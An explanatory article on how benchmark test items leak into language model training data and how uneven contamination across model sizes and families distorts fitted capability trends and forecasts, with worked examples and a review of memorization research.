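# Test-set contamination and model scale: how leaked benchmark data distorts capability forecasts

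## What test-set contamination is and how capability forecasts are made

Test-set contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test items, exact or reworded, in a language model's training data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adopts the definition of a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and a performance metric that a research community uses as a shared framework for comparing models. Researchers also forecast capabilities by plotting the benchmark scores of past models and extending the curve to models that nobody has built yet. If some of the past models were trained on the test items, both the curve and the forecast partly reflect memorization rather than skill.

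Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions (large models have billions), to make the actual next token more probable. Cross-entropy loss measures the remaining error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. A lower loss means better predictions, and a model that had memorized a passage would have a loss near zero on it. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Most developers then train it further on instructions, worked solutions and automatically graded tasks, which is called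 post-training.

Machine learning has long had a rule against testing a model on its own training data. The survey *Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that this rule was easy to follow in traditional language processing but became very hard to follow with web-scale training data. The position paper *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls it nearly inevitable that training data will include benchmark samples.

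### How test items reach the training data

The simplest way for test data to enter a training set is through a web page that contains a copy of the dataset. Deng and colleagues describe a 2021 analysis that found evaluation examples from several language datasets in C4, a web corpus that many developers have trained on. Overlap can also arise because a benchmark was built from existing text. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of French-English models, notes that HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, draws on video captions and articles from the how-to site WikiHow, and that Lambada, a word-prediction test, comes from a collection of books. A developer who trains on the same articles or books takes in test material even without using the benchmark's own files.

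Solutions to benchmark problems can appear online separately from the questions. Programmers post their answers to coding problems on GitHub, and Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which GPT models' pass rates correlated with the problems' popularity on that site and with their release dates. Popular problems may also be easier, so the correlation with popularity is weak evidence of leakage on its own. The correlation with release dates is harder to explain without leakage.

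Paraphrases and translations put a question and its answer into the corpus in different words, so exact matching misses them. Developers now also produce such text in bulk by having language models rewrite web pages as synthetic training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) audited rewritten text and flagged, in the worst configuration, 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents, or 0.057%. This low rate is only partly reassuring, because the audit looked for runs of ten consecutive words or tokens in common with a test item, and a rewriting model could easily break up such a run while keeping the answer.

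Test questions can also leak into training data through datasets derived from benchmarks, a route that *BAITBENCH* (2026) mentions in its review of evaluation failures. Someone adds explanations or variants to a set of test questions and publishes the result under a new name, and a developer downloads it to train a model.

Benchmark items can also leak into post-training data, where they may be whole tasks for software agents. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking all 1,535 training tasks in its collection against 3,251 evaluation instances from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for both exact copies and close paraphrases. Not every developer publishes such a check. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included apparent rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0 on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of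 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When asked separately to list its instructions for harmonizing a chorale, K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions contain none. This case is weak evidence on its own because vocal ranges appear in textbooks. The difference between the two versions is stronger evidence, although an automatic judge produced the counts.

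### Exact items, reworded items and practice on the task

Suppose that a benchmark contains an arithmetic question about a baker. The table shows three things that a training corpus might hold.

| Kind of training data | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact contamination | "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls remain? Answer: 18." |
| Reworded contamination | "Customers buy thirty rolls out of four trays of a dozen. What does the baker have left? Eighteen." |
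| Test-task training | "A gardener plants 5 rows of 8 bulbs and digs up 11. How many bulbs remain? Answer: 29." |

The baker texts reveal the answer to a test item, while the gardener text only gives practice in the method and answer format. Test-task training is training on data that resembles a benchmark's task or format but doesn't contain its test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) named the practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Their definition includes using question-answering templates in pretraining and choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. They regard the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

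Researchers differ on what counts as contamination. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) define it as any leak that gives a signal about the correct label of at least one test example. A leaked question without its answer generally does not meet this definition, although it may still raise the score, and other researchers do count it. A score gain alone also does not show which kind of data produced it. When Palavalli and colleagues continued the pretraining of GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, on test items from summarization datasets, it mostly scored no better than when they used similar items from outside the test set. One small, old model is weak evidence for a general rule, but the result is a reason not to attribute every unexpected gain to memorized answers.

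### Replicas, dose and the clean score

The number of replicas is how many times a test item or a whole test set appears in the training data. The dose is the share of training tokens that come from the test set. Larger models usually train on more text, so the same number of replicas usually means a smaller dose.

Pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, is roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. According to the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, a developer with a fixed compute budget gets the lowest loss at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training at that ratio is called compute-optimal, and training on more tokens per parameter is called overtraining. Developers often overtrain on purpose because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run than a large one.

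*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) used models of 34 million to 344 million parameters and MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems whose test set is about 1.4 million tokens long. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model trains on 680 million tokens, so one replica of the test set is a dose of about 0.2% of its training data. The largest trains on 6.9 billion tokens, so one replica is a dose of about 0.02%. Overtraining the largest model sixteenfold on fresh text would cut that dose to a sixteenth. In an actual web crawl, the additional text might contain more replicas, in which case the dose would fall by less or not at all.

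Neither quantity measures how much contamination changed a score, which requires knowing the clean score, the score the model would have had without contamination. Inflation is the observed score minus the clean score, in percentage points. The main difficulty in this subject is that the clean score belongs to a model with the same training minus the test items, and that model usually does not exist.

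An experimenter can measure the effect of exposure by training models with and without it. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new groups of programming tasks, each with four candidate values, and ensured that nothing in the task revealed the correct one. Singh then trained pairs of adapters, small sets of additional weights, on top of two existing models. One adapter in each pair received the answers to half of the tasks and the other received the rest, so every task had a result with exposure and a result without. Accuracy without exposure was about 25%, which is chance. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. The same comparison can be used on ordinary benchmarks, but these amounts do not carry over, because skill was useless on these tasks by design and each answer record appeared 32 times in training.

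For a finished public model, outsiders have to use substitutes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks an item wrong if the model can write it out in full, including the answer, without having it in the prompt. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, this lowers the score of Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from 100 to 3.66. The lower figure is not the model's clean score, because a model that had never seen HumanEval would presumably solve many of those problems, and leaked items that the model did not recite still earn full credit.

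### From scores to forecasts

To forecast benchmark performance, forecasters usually start by plotting models' scores against their pretraining compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale so that each step is a tenfold increase. Suppose three models trained with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations score 40%, 50% and 60%. A straight line through these points rises ten percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, and extending it to 10²⁴ operations gives a forecast of 70%.

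A line eventually runs past 100%, so many forecasters fit an S-curve instead. The common choice is the logistic function,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

where x is the logarithm of compute, m is the point at which the score reaches 50%, and k sets the steepness. The curve is flat while the benchmark is too hard for the models, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top. On a four-option multiple-choice test it has to start from 25%, the score of a model that guesses.

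Forecasters differ in which models they include. Some fit the curve to one model family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained on the same or similar data. Meta's Llama 1 family, for example, has versions with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Using one family keeps the data nearly constant, which is a great advantage, but gives the forecaster only a few points and a narrow range of compute.

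A fit pooled over families has more points and a wider range. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted

score = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · New + r,

where C is pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which scores start to rise above it, and α is the gain per unit of log compute. New equals 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ captures any advantage of newer models at equal compute (they found a large one, which they attribute mainly to test-task training). A forecaster who leaves out θ assumes that a unit of compute buys the same score in every family and every year. The fits were close, with R² above 0.9, but a close fit does not rule out that some families owe part of their position to leaked items.

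Forecasts can also plot capability against release date instead of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and fits these values so that an S-curve of capability minus difficulty matches the scores as closely as possible. A line through the models that were the best at their release rises by 0.55 units a year. Extending it puts the frontier at about 4.4 units in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a version of this scale up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reports that its frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. Leaked items on one benchmark should distort a composite like this less than a single-benchmark chart, provided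 that the model's other scores are uncontaminated.

### Shifted trends and tilted trends

A forecast based on contaminated scores can still be right about how much scores improve with more compute. If contamination adds five points to each of the three models' scores in the example above, they become 45, 55 and 65. This raises the forecast for 10²⁴ operations from 70% to 75%, but the slope is still ten points per tenfold increase in compute.

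Suppose instead that the inflation is 0, 5 and 10 points, because larger models memorize more of their training data. The scores are then 40, 55 and 70, the slope is 15, and the forecast is 85%. If the inflation is 10, 5 and 0 points, the slope is 5 and the forecast is 65%. If only the largest model gains 10 points, the scores are 40, 50 and 70, which looks like an acceleration. Inflation that varies with scale can change the slope of a trend, its shape, or both.

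We can't tell from general reasoning alone whether contamination makes capability trends too steep or too flat. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, found that larger models gain more from leaked items where they still have room to improve, which would make trends too steep. Schaeffer and colleagues found that overtraining on fresh text weakens the effect of contamination, which could flatten a trend if larger models are also more overtrained.

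Contamination also differs between model families. Under the strict matching rule in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base 73.8%, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base. If the developers with more contaminated corpora also train the larger models, a fit pooled across families attributes to compute a gain that came from the corpus. Contamination is then a confound, a factor that varies with the supposed cause (compute) and has its own effect on the outcome (the score), so the chart alone cannot separate the two. Differences in release date can cause the same error. A model that predates a benchmark cannot have trained on copies of the published dataset, though it may have seen the older articles or books behind some of the items, while later models train on a web that has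 had years to copy the dataset. Within a single family trained on a single corpus, all the models may have seen the same leaked items, and additional parameters do raise the score, but some of the rise is better recall of those items.

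## How uneven contamination changes a fitted trend

How much contamination inflates a benchmark score depends on how many test items leaked, how often the model recalls them, and how many of them it would otherwise have missed. All three change as models grow. A short formula combines them and shows when contamination makes a fitted trend too steep or too flat.

### A formula for the observed score

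Let g be the clean score, f the share of the benchmark's items that are in the training data, and m the recall rate, which is the probability that a model answers a contaminated item from memory when it could not otherwise have solved it. All three are fractions between 0 and 1. Then

observed score = g + f · m · (1 − g).

Take a benchmark of 400 items and a model with g = 0.50, f = 0.5 and m = 0.35. The model solves 200 items by skill and would miss the other 200. Of those it would miss, 100 are in its training data, and it recalls the answers to 35 of these. Its observed score is 235 out of 400, or 58.75%, so the inflation is 8.75 percentage points.

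The formula assumes that leaks are independent of difficulty, so without them the model would have missed the same share of leaked items as of the rest. It also assumes that memorization helps only on items the model would otherwise have missed. It doesn't account for the possibility that a leaked copy might contain a wrong answer and lower the model's score, or that training on test items might improve the model's skill on the other items.

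Test designers use nearly the same formula for guessing. In item response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together, some models give each item a floor, the probability that someone with no ability gets it right. The formula above can be rearranged as fm + (1 − fm)g, where fm takes the place of that floor. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) accordingly treats unusually high guessing rates as a warning sign of contamination, although implausible wrong options would also raise an item's guessing rate. Unlike a guessing floor, which is the same for every test-taker, fm can vary from model to model, and this difference is important for forecasting.

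Even if fm is the same for every model, contamination flattens the trend as well as raising it, because weaker models miss more items and therefore have more to gain from memory. With f = 0.5 and m = 0.4, for example, the observed score is 0.2 + 0.8g, so a clean gain of ten points appears as a gain of eight.

### When inflation grows with scale

Write f′, m′ and g′ for the change in each quantity per tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Inflation is the product f · m · (1 − g), and the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. The last factor shrinks as g rises, so its rate counts negatively. Inflation therefore grows with scale only if

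f′/f + m′/m > g′/(1 − g).

The observed trend is steeper than the clean one when exposure and recall together grow proportionally faster than the room for improvement shrinks, and flatter when they grow more slowly.

The right-hand side depends heavily on the models' clean scores. For a model with a clean score of 50% that gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, it is 0.10/0.50, or 20%. With the same gain at a clean score of 80%, it is 0.10/0.20, or 50%. If recall grows by 30% per tenfold increase in compute, it would therefore steepen the trend around a clean score of 50% and flatten it around 80%.

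Singh and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in the Llama 1 family. The larger models appeared to gain more from leaked items on GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH, HumanEval and MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects). They gained less on TriviaQA, HellaSwag, COPA and PIQA, the benchmarks on which the family scored highest. Singh and colleagues inferred these gains from overlap with the training corpus and did not retrain the models without the leaked items, so the result is consistent with the condition but does not prove it.

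Exposure probably rises over time as copies and near-copies of test items accumulate. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) raises the possibility that benchmark gains partly reflect "interpolation from a growing corpus". Recall could rise or fall, since in experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, larger models gained more from the same number of replicas, but additional fresh text weakened the effect.

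### A slope that is too steep

In this hypothetical example, real skill rises by ten points with each tenfold increase in compute across four models from one family. Half of the benchmark is in their training data, and the larger models recall it better.

| Pretraining compute (operations) | Clean score | Recall rate | Inflation (points) | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 30% | 5% | 1.75 | 31.75% |
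| 10²² | 40% | 15% | 4.5 | 44.5% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 35% | 8.75 | 58.75% |
| 10²⁴ | 60% | 60% | 12 | 72% |

A straight line through the observed scores rises 13.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 10 points for the clean scores. Extended to 10²⁶ operations, it gives a forecast of 99%, while the line through the clean scores gives 80%. The forecaster would not see a problem in the fit, because all four observed scores lie within half a point of the line.

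The 99% forecast is also too high for a contaminated model. At 10²⁶ operations the clean score is 80%, so even perfect recall could add only half of the remaining 20 points, to reach 90%. An S-curve fitted to the same observed scores gives a more sensible 89%, but one fitted to the clean scores gives 78%. Changing the shape of the curve doesn't remove the error, because the observed scores are already inflated.

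Contamination makes the slope fitted to the four invented models above 35% too steep, but it leaves their order unchanged. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) ranked 47 public models once by their answers to original benchmark items and once by their answers to paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. Only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed contamination out of line with the other models on both of the paper's checks. These results are reassuring for someone choosing between models but much less so for a forecaster, because the slope can be wrong even when the ranking is right. The method also cannot detect inflation that all the models share, because it compares them with one another.

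Schaeffer and colleagues fitted curves to contaminated models, using cross-entropy loss on the test set instead of the score. All three parameters of their curve changed with the number of test-set replicas in the training data: the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows, a multiplier, and the exponent that sets how quickly the loss falls. Their models were small, but a forecaster who corrected only the level of such a curve would still have the wrong rate of improvement.

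### Two model families on one chart

A slope can also be too steep when inflation does not grow with model size. Suppose the clean scores are those in the table, but the two larger models come from another developer, whose contaminated corpus adds 8 points to each score. The observed scores are then 30%, 40%, 58% and 68%. The pooled slope is 13.2 points per tenfold increase, and the forecast for 10²⁶ operations is 95%. If that developer had made the two smaller models instead, the slope would be 6.8 points and the forecast 73%.

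The usual remedy is to give each family its own intercept, so that only comparisons within a family determine the slope. Here this restores the correct 10 points, because inflation is constant within each family and each still gains 10 points between its smaller and its larger model. It does not correct the example with rising recall, because inflation there grows within a family. If all four models belong to one family, the intercept changes nothing. If they belong to two families of two, the gains within the families are 12.75 and 13.25 points, and the fitted slope is still 13.

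A family's offset could also come from better data or from test-task training. The corrected slope is right either way, but the forecaster does not know which family's level to use. *AI Cartography* (2026) notes that in public collections of models, size correlates with training recipes, data mixtures and compute budgets. It estimates scaling slopes with mixed-effects regression, which allows groups of models to have their own offsets.

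*MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), a study of financial forecasts by language models, shows how large this error can be in real data. In the pooled results, accuracy appeared to differ greatly between dates inside the models' training period and dates after it. But the two pools contained different models, whose baseline accuracies differed by up to thirty points. Within single models, the difference ranged from −0.6 to +4.7 points, about a tenth of the pooled difference.

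An intercept for exposure is harder to estimate. It has one level for models that could have seen the benchmark and another for models that could not. Xiao and Cheng tried to group models by whether their training data ended before or after a benchmark's release. In a dataset of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, 9 of the benchmarks had no model old enough to count as clean. In a larger dataset, the few clean models were old and weak, so exposure was correlated with capability.

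### False jumps and false slowdowns

Recall need not rise smoothly with scale. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the items leaked and that the four models recall 0%, 0%, 10% and 80% of them. The observed scores are 30%, 40%, 52.5% and 76%. A line through the first three predicts about 63% for the fourth model, 13 points below its observed score. A forecaster could easily mistake this gap for a breakthrough, although the clean score rose by the same ten points as at every earlier step.

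The error is worst on benchmarks that models can hardly solve. If g is close to zero, the formula reduces to f · m, and the curve measures only recall. If recall rose from near zero at some scale, it would look like the emergence of a new ability. Schaeffer and colleagues saw roughly this sort of sharp rise, with scores near the baseline up to 10 replicas of the test set and a jump at around 100. That threshold was in the number of replicas, though, and doesn't establish whether recall also has a threshold in model size.

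One way to check a suspected jump is to compare it with a second benchmark of the same skill. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models released after the AIME 2025 mathematics competition did better on it than their scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems, would predict. Across 90 models the shift was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This comparison is useful because a real improvement in mathematics should raise both scores. However, all 90 models were newer than MATH-500, so if the later ones also recalled more of that benchmark, the prediction would be too high and would hide some of the shift.

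Contamination can also make progress appear to stall when a developer cleans its training data. In the family with rising recall, the first three models score 31.75%, 44.5% and 58.75%. A line through these scores predicts 72% for the fourth. If the developer removes all test items from the fourth model's training data, it scores its clean 60%. That is 12 points below the forecast and barely above the third model's score, even though its clean score is ten points higher than the third model's.

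Observed gains also slow once recall is perfect. Suppose the same family continues to 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, with half of the items still in the data and perfect recall at both sizes. The clean scores are 70% and 80%, and the observed scores are 85% and 90%. The observed score rises 13 points from the previous model to the one at 10²⁵, but only 5 points from there to 10²⁶, because the models already get every leaked item right and can improve only on the other half.

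Scores can flatten near the top of a benchmark without contamination. Zhang and colleagues fitted the upper range of scores of several thousand models on six benchmarks and found that an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, which flattens near its ceiling, described it well. Scores can also flatten while capabilities keep growing. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older commonsense test, so their scores would not reflect the difference between them. Contamination makes scores approach the ceiling at lower compute. In the invented family, the observed score reaches 90% at 10²⁶ operations, while the clean score would need 10²⁷.

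### Whether easy items leak more often

These examples all assume that the leaked items are as hard as the rest. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, claim that leaked items are easier. They argue that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, while specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate, but they offer no data. *Excess Separability* (2026) similarly suggests that easy items are more likely to recur online because they are shorter and more templated, but calls the link only plausible.

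If the claim is right, the formula overstates inflation. Inflation depends on the room for improvement on the leaked items, so 1 − g should become 1 − h, where h is the clean score on those items alone. Suppose the invented benchmark has an easy half and a hard half whose scores average to the clean score used before, and the recall rates remain 5%, 15%, 35% and 60% whichever half leaks.

| Pretraining compute (operations) | Clean score, easy half | Clean score, hard half | Inflation if the easy half leaks (points) | Inflation if the hard half leaks (points) |
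|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 10²² | 70% | 10% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 10²³ | 85% | 15% | 2.6 | 14.9 |
| 10²⁴ | 95% | 25% | 1.5 | 22.5 |

When the easy half leaks, the fitted slope is 10.1 points per tenfold increase, almost the same as the clean slope of 10. The larger models recall far more of the leaked items, but they would have solved nearly all of them anyway. When the hard half leaks, the slope is 16.9 points, and a straight-line fit passes 100% before 10²⁶ operations. So if the claim about easy items is true, contamination should distort forecasts less than it would if hard items leaked.

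*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry in real models. The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models the same way, except that one also saw inserted copies of test items. They used the models' answers to simulate MMLU tests in which 30% of the items were heavily contaminated. The typical error of the uncorrected score was 0.5 points when the contaminated items were easy, 10.3 when they were of medium difficulty, 29.2 when they were hard and 13.1 when they were chosen at random. Leaking 30% of the items can inflate a score by at most 30 points, so the inflation from hard items was close to that limit.

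Data on which questions leak do not support a general rule that easier ones leak more often. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and compared the average accuracy of ten models on the questions they found and the ones they did not. On MMLU, the models got 85% of the online questions right and 75% of the others. The online questions may have been easier, but memorization of equally hard questions would also explain the gap. On 8 of the 12 benchmarks, accuracy was lower on the online questions. Exposure should only raise accuracy, so the online questions on those benchmarks were probably no easier than the rest, though many of the differences were small and the search missed many copies. A question's origin may matter more than its difficulty. Questions from student exams turned up online more often,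 and many of the copies were on flashcard and tutoring sites, where specialist exams can leak too.

Difficulty also undermines the common correction of dropping the leaked items and scoring the rest. Suppose the easy half leaked in the invented example at 10²⁴ operations. The observed score is 61.5% and the remaining hard half scores 25%, which suggests an inflation of 36.5 points when the true figure is 1.5. If the hard half leaked instead, the observed score is 82.5% and the remaining easy half scores 95%, so contamination appears to have lowered the score by 12.5 points when it raised it by 22.5. Wei and colleagues found errors in the same direction when they gave less weight to items that looked memorized. The typical error rose from 0.5 to 7.5 points when the contaminated items were easy, and fell only from 29.2 to 22.3 when they were hard.

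*Excess Separability* proposes matching suspected and unsuspected items on difficulty. The analyst gives every item to a panel of reference models that either predate the benchmark or have training data verified as clean, then resamples both groups until they are equally hard for the panel. The panel's results could also help identify leaks, since *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (2023) suggests flagging any model that does well on hard items and badly on simpler ones. But matching needs unsuspected items that are as hard as the suspected ones, and few remain when most of the hard items have leaked. Wei and colleagues instead used a second language model to predict which contaminated items the first would have solved without help. When they replaced all the observed answers with these predictions, the typical error for hard leaked items was still 10.5 points.

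## What model outputs show about memorization at different sizes

The recall rate partly determines whether contamination makes a trend too steep or too flat, but researchers can't determine it from a benchmark score. Many have instead looked for memorized text in the outputs of finished models. This requires no retraining, so they can study models far larger than most of them could afford to train. The method measures how much text a model can reproduce, which is related to the recall rate but not the same.

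### The extraction test

In an extraction test, the tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix. The model continues the prefix by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. If the continuation matches the suffix exactly, the passage counts as extractable. For the baker question, the tester might supply "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each" and check whether the model continues with "and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls remain? Answer: 18."

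Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, ran this test on GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public text collection. The suffixes were 50 tokens long, or about 25 words. The share of extractable passages rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and this log-linear trend fitted the data almost perfectly (R² of 99.8%).

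Larger models also predict unfamiliar text better, which could have produced the same trend. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different web corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and the passages it completed were mostly number sequences and stock phrases. GPT-2's completion rate did not grow with model size. This is good evidence that the larger GPT-Neo models had memorized more.

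The figure of 19 points can't be assumed to hold for benchmarks, because the sample deliberately over-represented repeated passages. In a random sample of the Pile, the largest model reproduced the ends of 1,000-token passages 7% of the time and the smallest 4%, a difference of less than 2 points per tenfold increase in size.

The rate also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, and models rarely reproduced passages repeated only a few times in the corpus. Longer prompts raised the rate too, with the 6-billion-parameter model completing 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. Many benchmark questions are short, so an extraction test on them gives the model little context and may miss much of what it has stored.

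Larger models also memorized more in other families, but the amounts varied widely. T5 models learn to fill in deleted words, and the 3-billion-parameter T5 model memorized 3.5% of passages repeated 100 times, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about that size. Meta trained its OPT models on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with the Pile, and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model. The corpus mattered more than a 500-fold difference in size, although Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was careful cleaning or a different mix of text. *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, likewise found more memorization in larger GPT-3-style models, but not consistently in models with a separate encoder and decoder. A forecaster who pools families therefore can't correct for memorization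 with one formula based on size.

### Predicting a large model's memory from a small one

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether a small model could be used to identify, with less compute, what a larger model trained on the same data had memorized. They used Pythia, a family of models that all saw the same data in the same order, and checked whether each model, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32. The 12-billion-parameter model had memorized 95.6% of the passages that the 70-million-parameter model had memorized, but these shared passages made up only 19.7% of everything the larger model had memorized. The 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized 79.5% of the 12-billion-parameter model's memorized passages.

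If a small model has memorized a passage, larger models in the same family probably have too, but they may also have memorized passages that the small model hasn't. If leaked benchmark items follow this pattern, a family's small models can pass a contamination check while its largest model recalls many of the items, which makes the trend in scores across model sizes too steep. Testing the large model partway through training is also unreliable. When the 12-billion-parameter model was 58% of the way through training, it had memorized about 71% of the early passages that the finished model could reproduce.

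### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage capacity by training models on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them better than chance by memorizing them. Their information content is also known exactly. A token drawn from 2,048 equally likely options carries 11 bits, so a string of 64 tokens carries 704. The trained model's cross-entropy loss on the string gives the number of bits still needed to encode it with the model's help. If that number is 204, the model has stored the other 500 bits. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits over the whole dataset and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

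The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) contrasts the estimate by Morris and colleagues, which came from random strings, with an earlier one of about 2 bits per parameter, which came from synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and a different family of models, and found 0.78 bits per parameter. In both random-data experiments, capacity still grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

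At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, it has about 0.002 bits of storage per token, so it can memorize only a tiny part of its corpus. Even a small model has room for a benchmark, however. The answer key to 10,000 four-option questions contains 20,000 bits, which would fit into fewer than 6,000 parameters, though the model would need more space to recognize the questions.

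The recall rate therefore depends on whether the model stores leaked test items or something else during training, not on its capacity alone. On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full, and that this memorization then declined as more data pushed them towards general patterns. That fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that additional fresh text weakens the effect of contamination.

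### Calibrating against text the model cannot have seen

A model that completes a training passage may have memorized it, or the passage may be easy to predict. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, separate the two explanations by running the same test on comparable text from after the model's training cutoff. They used OLMo 2, a model family whose training data is public, and collected 5,000 Wikipedia passages that were in the data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the cutoff.

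With 10-token suffixes, the 32-billion-parameter model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, estimated from the unseen passages, was 1.84%, so predictable text could account for about 24% of the apparent memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. These results support Carlini and colleagues' use of 50-token suffixes and weaken claims of memorization based on a few matching words.

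Cooper and colleagues also replaced the exact match with a finer score, the probability that the model assigns to the whole suffix. They compare each training passage with N unseen passages and calculate

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

The passage counts as memorized if p is at or below a limit chosen in advance, such as 0.1%. With a limit of 0.1%, the test wrongly flags at most 0.1% of unseen passages in the long run, provided that they otherwise resemble the training passages. The table shows the share of training passages flagged as memorized, minus the false-positive rate, for 50-token suffixes.

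| Target false-positive rate | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.74% | 3.68% | 3.70% |
| 1% | 7.62% | 9.08% | 11.38% |
| 10% | 15.78% | 19.82% | 23.22% |

Each model has its own threshold, based on its scores on unseen text, so a larger model's better general prediction isn't counted as memorization. Measured memorization still rises with size after this correction, but the amount depends on the limit. From the smallest model to the largest, it rises by about 1 point at the strictest limit and by 7.4 points at the loosest. At the strictest limit, the two larger models are statistically indistinguishable. These results don't give forecasters a single slope of memorization against size, and three models tested on Wikipedia text are a narrow basis for claims about benchmark questions.

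The result also depends on comparison text that the model has not seen. Twelve of the 5,000 supposedly unseen passages contained older material, and removing those twelve in a related test of the largest model raised measured memorization at the tightest possible limit from 0.44% to 3.06%.

Cooper and colleagues compared a book in the training data with a newer one by the same author. By this test, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the text would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, so an ordinary extraction test would have missed most of what the model had memorized. The same model showed almost no memorization of *Killer Instinct*, a thriller also in its training data, so exposure does not guarantee memorization.

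### Why a small model can look clean

An exact-match test requires every token to be right, so it exaggerates small differences in memorization. Suppose a large model recalls each token of a leaked 50-token item 98% of the time, a small model does so 90% of the time, and errors are independent. The large model will reproduce the whole item with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, and the small one with probability 0.90⁵⁰, or 0.5%. The test would therefore rarely detect contamination in the small model. But if the answer to the item is a single token, the small model still recalls it 90% of the time, and its score is almost as inflated as the large model's.

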